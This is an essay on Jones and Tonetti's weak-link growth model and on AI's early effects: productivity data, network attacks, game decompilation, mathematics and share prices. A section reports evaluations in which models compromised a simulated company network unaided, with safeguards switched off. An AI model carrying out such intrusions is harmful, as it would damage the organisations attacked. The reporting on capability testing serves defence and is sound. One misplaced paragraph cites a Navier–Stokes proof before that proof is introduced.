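In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen used live music to explain why some services keep getting more expensive. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes four players as long as it did in Beethoven's day. But the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects schools, nursing and other work in which productivity rises slowly.

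Baumol's cost disease slows national growth because spending shifts towards the slow sectors. Suppose half of all spending goes to a sector whose productivity grows by 5% a year, and half to a sector with no productivity growth. The economy starts out growing by 2.5% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' outputs (σ) is 0.5 and workers can move freely between sectors, the fast sector's share of spending falls to 23% after fifty years, and growth falls to about 1.1% a year.

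Computers seem to have followed this pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. American growth has stayed at around 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that a forecaster in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might easily have predicted faster growth.

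Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Firms bought far more computing power but ended up spending a smaller share of their income on it, as expected if σ is below 1.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

An economy can escape the cost disease by automating more tasks, which leaves fewer that improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much this has mattered. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

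A firm switches from people to machines when the machine's cost has just fallen to the worker's, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this difference in American private business has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year since 1950. At that rate, the machine does the task for about half the worker's cost after twenty years.

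They measure the effect on total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital. It follows

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity. With the paper's figures, the right-hand side is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, almost all of it from machines.

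Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The machines' share of income would have fallen from its actual 42% to practically nothing, because they would have become extremely cheap at a fixed set of tasks while people did everything else. Stopping automation in car manufacturing in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of the industry's productivity growth. For retail and software, the loss is 50%.

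This history is a good reason not to treat the 2% gain from unlimited software as a forecast. The calculation assumes that machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, but in Jones and Tonetti's accounting, most past growth came from machines spreading to new tasks. Unlimited software would surely spread too, for example to bookkeeping that people still do by hand.

The 87% figure is shaky because it relies on a chatbot's estimates. No archive records which tasks machines did in each year, so Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research list essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. It estimated that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times.

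Their own checks show that the results depend heavily on the chatbot's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and nearly all productivity growth could have had other causes. The loss from freezing automation also depends on σ, rising from 57% with σ at 0.1 to 134% with σ at 0.5. A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen since 1950 if automation had been frozen.

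The published numbers have also changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. An earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reproduces, estimates that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. The 29 March version gives a gap of at least 3 points across the sectors it covers, and includes a warning that the numbers may still change. The direction of the result is easy to believe, since an economy that had automated nothing new since 1950 would still have typists and no cash machines, but the size isn't yet reliable.

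### Two simulated futures

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Society spends part of its output on new ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The extra output then pays for more research. Growth therefore speeds up in every version of the model, at least for several decades.

The model is run with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues past trends, and machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in private business overall. In the second, AI breaks with the past, and machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry.

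| | AI continues past trends | The whole economy behaves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead in improvement over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

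The model leaves out limits on land, energy and raw materials, so its result of infinite income means only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

Jones and Tonetti use the same σ, 0.3, in both simulations. One produces 2.5% growth and the other an explosion because machines improve faster in the second, and so take over the remaining tasks sooner. Somebody could therefore accept everything the paper assumes about weak links and still expect enormous growth by the 2040s. Many readers have nonetheless taken it as proof that weak links will keep growth slow, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links.

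### The last essential tasks

Suppose people always have to do 5% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. If everything else became free, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5% of tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the simulations.

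A limit of this kind could still be so high that slow growth afterwards would be little cause for complaint. If everyone who lost other work moved into the last tasks and did them equally well, about 13 times as many people would be doing them, and output would be around 48 times today's.

If machines can also do the last 5%, output no longer requires people, and machines can build more machines without them. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that 5% of equipment wears out each year, and that the economy initially produces 40 cents of output a year per dollar of equipment. The stock of equipment then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If better technology doubles what a dollar of equipment produces, the stock grows by 11% a year, and if it doubles again, by 27%. While people are essential, extra machines add less and less output because they share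 the same workers, but nothing in the model causes this slowdown once people aren't essential.

There is also an intermediate case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The result then depends on how strongly ideas, machines and output reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti summarise this in a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

g = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

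where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. If Φ is 1 or more and the population is growing, growth explodes. The computing version has a Φ of about 2. The version that continues past trends has 0.95, which implies eventual growth of 19% a year, though the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

Small changes make a huge difference near 1, since a Φ of 0.9 gives 9% a year and 0.99 gives 99%. Jones and Tonetti also offer a rough formula:

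Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43x)/3

The variable x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The chatbot's estimate for private business, 1.7%, puts Φ very close to 1. Halving x lowers Φ to 0.57, which implies eventual growth of only 1.3% a year. The model's long-run prediction therefore ranges from stagnation to explosive growth within the plausible error of the chatbot's estimate.

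Growth over the next few decades depends less on whether machines can ever do the last few tasks, such as running a kindergarten. If machines improve as they have in the past, Jones and Tonetti find almost identical growth for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or none. If machines improve at the computer industry's pace, the difference would matter before 2060.

### How well the assumptions hold up

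The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 on average, and individual studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, which include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for the stages of software production, which is close to the value Jones and Tonetti chose.

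However, all these estimates come from ordinary price changes, and AI may cause much larger ones. A family that wouldn't consider replacing its children's school if private tutoring became 10% cheaper might do so if excellent tutoring became free. Substitution could also get harder once firms and families have made the easy swaps. The exact value of σ matters a lot, because unlimited cognitive work would make the economy 38 times as large if σ were 0.9, compared with 19% larger if it were 0.3.

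Today's cost shares are a weaker foundation. The 2% for software covers only the industry that publishes it, so it misses programs that companies such as banks write for their own use. More importantly, cost shares reflect what people buy at current prices. *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (金融界, 2026), a summary of a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that investment related to data centres could exceed $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, or more than 2% of American GDP. For that investment to pay off, computers' share of income would probably have to grow, after shrinking for 25 years. It could grow even with σ below 1, because newly automated tasks raise the share while cheaper machines lower it. A rising share would therefore suggest that AI was spreading to new tasks faster than its price was falling.

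The model also has a fixed list of tasks. Tilling the soil is one task, whether a farmer uses a spade, an ox or a tractor with satellite navigation. Jones and Tonetti fixed the list because, when every task is essential, adding a new one can reduce output in the model, which would be an odd effect for an invention to have. But a fixed list leaves out products that aren't just better versions of old ones. It also leaves out new human work that automation creates, such as reviewing AI-written code, which could itself become a weak link.

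Critics have most reason to question the assumed speed of automation. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, halving those tasks takes 41 years, compared with about 17 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones and to the paper, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. For the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", it gives annual growth of 13% by 2040, while the March version of the paper gives just under 10%, so the simulations have apparently changed.

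The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% to about 26% between February and August, which makes 4.2% a year look low. But Anthropic is one company, automating work its staff understand unusually well. Across the American economy, people used generative AI in 6.3% of working hours in May, mostly as an aid. Jones and Tonetti treat the computer industry's pace as an extreme. It is extreme compared with history, but an AI that could do any remote job would probably exceed it, at least for cognitive tasks.

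### Lower and higher estimates

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who reckoned in 2024 that within ten years AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy's work and cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much.

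Acemoglu's estimate already looks too low. American workers reported in May 2026 that AI saved them 2.2% of their working hours. Labour receives a little over half of the value of business output, so total factor productivity would already have risen by about 1.2% if people had used the saved time as productively as the rest of their working hours. They surely spent some of it on breaks or unnecessary work, and people tend to exaggerate how much time AI saves them. But Acemoglu estimated a little over half that gain over ten years. His method, which multiplies the affected share of the economy by the average saving, is sound for small changes, but his inputs reflected what AI could do in 2023, when few economists expected it to write most of a company's code three years later.

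The high estimates come from models in which AI automates both production and research. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that fully automating both can make growth explode, and that bottlenecks can prevent it. Tom Davidson in 2021, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in 2023, examined whether AI could produce "explosive" growth, commonly defined as about 30% a year. Erdil doubts that software alone will set off an intelligence explosion soon, but takes seriously the possibility of explosive economic growth once AI and robots can replace workers in general.

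In Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model, the speed of automation depends on investment. Spending on chips and better methods increases the computing power available to AI, which lets AI do more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more chips. Investors who expect large profits can therefore bring automation forward, which can't happen in a forecast that extrapolates from past trends. Including investment suits an economy that already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. But the model requires an estimate of how much computing power it takes to automate each remaining kind of work, and nobody has good data on that.

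Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model focuses on the hardest human tasks. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If people can always move to more complex work, and automation is slow enough, wages can keep rising. Jones and Tonetti ask a similar question about the last few per cent of tasks.

The models' results for full automation are mostly similar, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model. The models differ on when full automation might come and on whether some essential work will always need a person.

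### American productivity in 2026

A weakness of the fast simulation is that it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, while American productivity grew by only 2.4% in the latest year. Productivity growth has clearly picked up, however. It has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), compared with 1.5% from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019.

AI probably isn't the main reason productivity has improved. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity so far and that the pickup mostly reflects factors that came before generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the newest models or the strong third quarter. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

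The third quarter's 4.9% annual rate of productivity growth is weak evidence. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% over the three months, which would amount to 4.9% if that pace lasted a full year. A month earlier the official estimate was 3.6%, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported. Earlier in the year, BLS revisions to hours worked had raised the average growth rate since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

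Revisions of this size are much larger than the changes in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, where growth rises by half a percentage point in about fifty years, or 0.01 points a year. Nobody could detect that in a productivity release. The fast simulation is easier to test because, if its dates are right, growth should exceed 6% by 2030, which is too large a change for any plausible revision to hide.

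Some industries may be changing sooner. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector, which includes software publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. The bank's *AI and Productivity* (2026) describes how companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though they have an obvious incentive to do so. A gain in one sector has a limited effect on national growth. If a sector produces 5% of output and its productivity growth rises by 6 percentage points, national growth rises by 0.3 points.

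Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the surge in productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while output grew quickly. This is true almost by definition, since productivity is output divided by hours, so it doesn't establish that AI did the work of the people employers didn't hire.

### Building AI and using it

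US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI contributed a lot to this growth, largely because companies were building it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, on the first official estimates, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%. Consumer spending was also strong.

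A new data centre counts towards GDP when companies build it, even if nobody ever uses it. But GDP includes only domestic production, and the Federal Reserve paper puts imports, mostly high-tech equipment, at about half of spending on data centres, according to 金融界. If a company spends $100 million on one, GDP therefore rises by around $50 million. In the third quarter, exports fell and imports rose, and trade took 3.2 percentage points off growth, according to 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*.

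Investment also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. Suppose data-centre spending rises from 1% of GDP to 2% in a year and half of the increase goes to imports. Growth is half a point higher that year. If spending then stays at 2%, it adds nothing to the next year's growth, and if it falls back to 1%, it lowers growth by half a point. Better AI would change this only if people using it produced more.

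The investment can raise output per hour as well, without any improvement in technology:

growth in output per hour ≈ growth in total factor productivity + capital's share × growth in capital per hour

With capital's share of income at 42%, a 1% increase in equipment per hour worked raises labour productivity by about 0.4%. Labour productivity may therefore rise during a building boom partly because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity excludes this effect but still includes every other kind of improvement. The most convincing evidence that AI is raising productivity would be faster growth in total factor productivity among firms that use AI heavily, such as insurers or law firms, that continued after data-centre spending had levelled off.

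Another hint comes from labour's share of American business output outside farming, which fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the weak-link model, labour's share falls when the automation of new tasks raises machines' share of income faster than cheaper machines lower it. But the American decline began long before generative AI, and higher profit margins can reduce labour's share without automation. At nonfinancial corporations, profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter, while labour costs per unit fell by only 0.8%.

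## Social changes that arrive before the economic gains

Charles Jones argues that the weak links that delay AI's economic gains may also make its dangers arrive sooner. Production requires every essential step to work, so the failure of one step may be enough to stop it. Jones gives the example of a criminal who could use an AI that is better than any person at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

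In the weak-link formula, losing a task can lower output far more than having an unlimited amount of it would raise output. Suppose a task accounts for 5% of costs and σ is 0.5. An unlimited amount of it would raise output by about 5%, but losing 90% of it would lower output by 31%, and losing 99% would lower it by 83%. Card payments might be such a task in a supermarket. The shop would sell hardly any more food with better card machines, but it would lose many customers on a day without them. The loss shrinks once the shop finds a substitute, such as taking cash, so the formula describes the first days of a failure better than the months that follow.

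Attackers, too, usually have to complete several steps: get into a network, reach something valuable and escape notice. A defender who interrupts any of these can stop them. But attackers lose little when they fail, so they can try many targets. If an attack has a 2% chance of working on any one company, someone who tries 200 companies has a 98% chance of getting into at least one. By comparison, a manufacturer whose product needs 200 steps, each 98% reliable, would get through all of them less than 2% of the time. The 98% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't because companies use much of the same software, but making many attempts with little effort still helps an attacker who needs only one success.

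### Attack and defence in computer security

A program can easily check whether an attack has worked, which makes attacks well suited to automation. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports this argument from Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Defence often has no clear sign of success, because a quiet month may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. Defenders also have to act on systems that people are using, where a bad fix can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

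In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its hardest test of hacking ability so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

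Progress has been very quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of AISI's easier networks, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

The December test has large caveats. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and that rate would apply only to this network. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours and cut off access, though many companies have nobody watching at night.

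Some targets are still too hard for attackers. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones in tests on real software and hardware, but none at the top level. Criminals also have to turn access into money without getting arrested, and technical skill only partly helps with that.

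Safeguards on the leading models mostly delay misuse, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at carrying out attacks, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap. It cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

For defenders, the slow part is often installing a fix that already exists. Suppose a company takes 30 days to test and install a fix, and attackers need 25 days after the fix's release to exploit the flaw. The company is exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, even though its staff work as fast as before. Installing the fix within a day would close the gap. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours and to connect fewer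 systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That advice is hard to follow for a hospital whose scanner runs on old software that staff are afraid to restart.

The number of fixes is also growing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the makers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. AI helped to find many such flaws, which is partly good news. In the long run, AI may even favour defenders, because developers can search a program for flaws before anyone else sees it. But organisations first have to get through years of neglected maintenance, which NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes to "tech on the cheap".

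Until early November, experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in fixes. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI mainly made familiar attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent. It gave typical attackers no new abilities, and none of the weaknesses involved were new. Some of these attacks may have replaced manual ones, so total harm may have risen less than the number of AI-assisted attacks. The timing fits Jones's argument, but the harm so far is much smaller than that of a financial system failure.

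### The volunteers who rebuilt video games

Game companies usually sell games without their source code. In matching decompilation, volunteers write new source code that compiles to exactly the same program as the original. They can then use this code to adapt an old game to a new device, change it or preserve it. A computer can immediately check whether the two programs match, so the original game is a ready-made verifier for any attempt to rebuild it.

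On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a site that tracked projects to reverse-engineer video games, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, is quoted in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) as saying that rebuilding even a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work far quicker. People were using AI to complete volunteers' unfinished code and releasing barely functional versions, which Encounter called "hostile forks", before the volunteers were done.

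The site had shown how much of each game volunteers had finished, and watching the percentage rise kept them motivated when each fraction of a percent took real effort. Encounter says AI turned this into "a hollow numbers game". The percentage was still accurate, since the rebuilt code did match the original, but it no longer showed what the volunteers cared about.

The closure wasn't complete. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reports that the site will keep its records of existing projects. One administrator's account can't represent everyone who enjoys these games, and more rebuilt games are appearing than ever. But McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026) reports that some communities have given up altogether. Hardly any of this would appear in economic statistics, because the volunteers were unpaid.

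Commercial software may be next. Koebler describes mostly functional AI-written copies of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office. A copy of Office has to satisfy people as well as match a file, so it is harder to check than a rebuilt game. But copying an existing product removes most of the decisions about what to build, which are normally among the hardest parts of a software project to automate.

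De Toffoli and Duede quote the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who called the Navier–Stokes proof "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" for mathematics. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess survived the shock, but its tournaments can ban computers, whereas decomp.dev's administrator could no longer track which projects people were leading.

### Mathematicians and their students

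Three days after OpenAI announced that proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, published a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories argue that solving problems was only ever a proxy for understanding. A person's solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now treat solutions as the goal, and often announce them too quickly to explain the methods or credit earlier work. The signatories fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

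A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not anybody learns from it. This mattered little when people wrote the proofs, because they could rarely finish one without understanding a good deal. AI can produce proofs that nobody understands, so universities that reward mathematicians for proofs may no longer be rewarding the understanding they want. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", which would show why an idea is natural as well as why it is true. No program can check that, so committees would have to judge it, and AI may also become good at explaining.

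Other mathematicians are less worried about the subject itself. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls OpenAI's October release of more than 700 papers a watershed, but also says that the papers were "atrociously written" and that some were wrong. The papers made little progress on the central problems of the Langlands program, which connects number theory to other fields. Calegari says that solving every problem in the program wouldn't finish number theory, just as the periodic table didn't finish chemistry. Calegari wants mathematicians to change how they hire, publish and train students, since they control those things but not AI companies.

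Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, expects AI to increase the need for people who can understand difficult ideas. Suppose an AI system designs an enormous fusion power station based on new principles. A proof that it is safe would apply only to a mathematical model of the station, and somebody would have to judge whether the model fits the real one. Sahai objects to leaving this judgment to AI because people would then accept huge decisions for reasons no human community understands. This is a strong argument that society should want more mathematicians, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay for them.

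Students have to choose what to study before the economic effects are clear. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes a student who came to discuss the Navier–Stokes proof the day after it was announced and said, "I really need some therapy". Another no longer felt like putting in any effort. Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, heard from an undergraduate who had hoped for an academic career and felt completely lost, and he advises students to carry on. These are a few teachers' stories, and Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds mathematicians' public responses generally positive. Next year's applications for mathematics degrees would be better evidence of whether students are being discouraged.

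A student who chooses a subject at 19 is planning for the next forty years, so a forecast, even a wrong one, can change the decision even if no mathematician has lost a job. If Sahai is right about the need for mathematicians but students believe the opposite, there will be a shortage, and training more researchers will take about a decade.

### Why share prices move first

Investors also act on forecasts, including those who buy shares in AI companies such as Anthropic. Suppose an AI company sells shares to the public at $80 each, and the price falls to $75 within a week and climbs to $110 a week later. The amount of useful work its models do can't have changed nearly as much in those two weeks.

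A share is worth what its owner expects to receive in the future. In the simplest model,

price = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payment to the owner, g is how fast investors expect payments to grow, and r is the yearly return they require. If D is $1, r is 8% and g is 4%, the share is worth $25. If investors decide that g will be 5%, it is worth $33.33, a third more, although the company hasn't earned an extra cent. At that price, about three quarters of the value comes from payments more than ten years away.

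A high share price is evidence of what investors expect, not that output has risen, and investors have often been wrong about new technologies. They may also expect an AI company to take customers from other software companies, which could make its shares valuable without making the economy much larger.

Selling shares adds almost nothing to GDP because it mainly exchanges money for ownership, but high expectations can bring forward real investment in data centres.

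### What lets a change skip the slow steps

The early changes all happened entirely on computers, needed nobody's permission in advance, and could be made by one person or company without waiting for others.

| Change | Purely digital | No permission needed | One actor is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a company's network | Yes | Yes, though it is a crime | Yes |
| Releasing a rebuilt game | Yes | In practice, though copyright may apply | Yes |
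| Publishing a proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buying or selling shares | Yes | Mostly | Yes, though prices depend on everyone |
| Handling insurance claims with AI | Yes | No | No |
| Selling a new medicine | No | No | No |

Processing insurance claims is as digital as attacking a network, so being digital isn't enough for automation to bring change quickly. An insurer needs other people's agreement to automate claims, whereas a criminal ignores the law and risks punishment afterwards. Jones's virology example falls between the two, because hacking a laboratory is digital but making a pathogen takes materials and physical work.

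Some benefits of AI may also arrive early and be just as hard to find in the productivity figures. A tenant who gets a confusing letter can ask AI to explain it that evening, without waiting for a law firm to reorganise. If the explanation is free, it adds nothing to GDP.

People can also deliberately reintroduce a delay. If AI companies let only approved security teams use their best models for finding flaws, and open models take six months to catch up, defenders have six months to install fixes. That is enough for a company that needs 30 days, but it doesn't help one running software whose maker no longer issues fixes.
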